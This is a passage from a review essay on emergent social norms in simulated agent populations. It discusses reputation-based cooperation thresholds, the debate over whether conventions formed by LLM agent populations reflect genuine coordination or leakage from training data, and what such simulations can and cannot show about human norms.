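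Cooperation also required enough *discriminators*, agents that cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Suppose a share q of the population discriminates, and cooperating takes c from an agent and gives b to its partner. A good reputation is then worth about qb in the next game, so a patient agent does better by cooperating with a good partner if q is above c/b. If b is five times c, the threshold is about one agent in five, nearly the same as the share of retaliators needed on Son and colleagues' graphs. Chiva Gil found such a threshold in the simulations. Stern Judging needed fewer discriminators than Simple Standing, and the details of the learning algorithm affected how often the population reached the threshold before defection took over.

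In this literature, "social norm" means the rule for judging reputations. Chiva Gil assigned that rule centrally, so the experiment doesn't show agents developing their own. The agents did learn to act on the rule without a care weight or a special reward for punishing. An agent gained from a good reputation only because others took reputation into account, so its cooperation depended on their conduct, roughly as Bicchieri describes. Chiva Gil plans to replace the judge with gossip between agents, which could be incomplete or dishonest.

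### The dispute over language-model agents

Language models pose a further problem because they may have learned about norms in training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents running on the same model play a game in random pairs. Each agent named one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five games, but the instructions mentioned only one other player, not the wider population.

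The populations converged on a single letter with all four models tested, usually within about 15 rounds. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference in their first game. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 began almost evenly split but soon favoured M. This bias appeared in how they responded to past failures. After two failed matches, an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q next 45 per cent of the time, while one that had played M and then Q chose M 85 per cent of the time.

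Once every agent used the same letter, the researchers also introduced agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the population ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. These results are good evidence of a convention, since agents changed when others did. They don't show a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because nobody singled agents out for punishment when they used a different letter.

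Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first was that the simulation code made agents keep only the last matching word, so it was trivial that they repeated it. The second was that the models might be reproducing research in their training data (*data leakage*). Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would converge. They argued that disguising the letters wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the structure, and that researchers would need a completely new game or control over the training data.

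In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that repeating a successful letter doesn't explain agreement across a population. If different pairs agreed on different letters and stuck to them, the population would never reach a consensus. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. A model reproducing a remembered outcome should also have resisted the minority that converted the group.

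In the researchers' data from the two-letter game, agents with one past game nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. If they followed this rule exactly and remembered only the last game, a mismatched pair would swap letters. The number of agents using each letter would never change, so the population couldn't converge. Consensus must therefore have come from something else, such as how agents used longer memories or their occasional departures from the rule.

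The reply convincingly explains how the group reached agreement, but not where the agents' ways of responding came from. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model may have learned from its training data to repeat what works, and see no problem in this. Similarly, agents with care weights get their individual dispositions from outside, while the group's pattern arises through interaction. Barrie and Törnberg note that people have a similar problem, since economics students reach the equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

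### From simulated agents to people

Agents have learned to punish for different reasons. Hughes and colleagues' agents did so because falling behind others reduced their reward, Köster and colleagues' agents because the environment rewarded them for it, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents because they gained by punishing along with the group. People also punish free riders, but we can't tell from this which of these motives, if any, they share with the agents.

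Simulations can show that a mechanism is able to produce a result. Before the silly-rules experiment, it was unclear whether a pointless taboo could help a group enforce a useful one, and the experiment provides a working example. Köster and colleagues warn that this example doesn't explain why people have such rules. An evolutionary explanation would also have to show that individuals who leave enforcement to others don't gain enough to displace those who enforce the rules. They add that a population of 12 agents is too small to represent a human society.

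A mechanism is more plausible the more closely the agents behave like people. In a DeepMind article with the same title as the paper, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) mention agents that learned to take turns cleaning a river. Human players found the same solution, although the game allowed others, such as dividing the territory. *Punish and Voice* goes further by simulating a laboratory experiment in which people could punish one another, send messages or do both. Its agents weigh self-interest against how prominent a norm has become. *Punish and Voice* treats a resemblance between agents and people as support for a plausible explanation. However, a different model might fit the same results equally well, and the fit is weaker evidence if researchers designed the agents with those results in mind.

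Flint Ashery and colleagues don't use language models as substitutes for people, and they warn that the collective biases they found may be peculiar to the models. If so, using a population of these models to predict how a human norm would change could give misleading results, even though learning from human writing might seem to make them better substitutes.

Simulations are more useful when rival mechanisms lead to different predictions about people. If silly rules help by giving people practice at enforcing rules, children in communities with many silly rules should become accurate enforcers earlier. If they help by revealing whether a group enforces its rules, they should matter most where people have reason to doubt this, for instance after many strangers have arrived. Researchers would have to study children and communities to find out which prediction is right.
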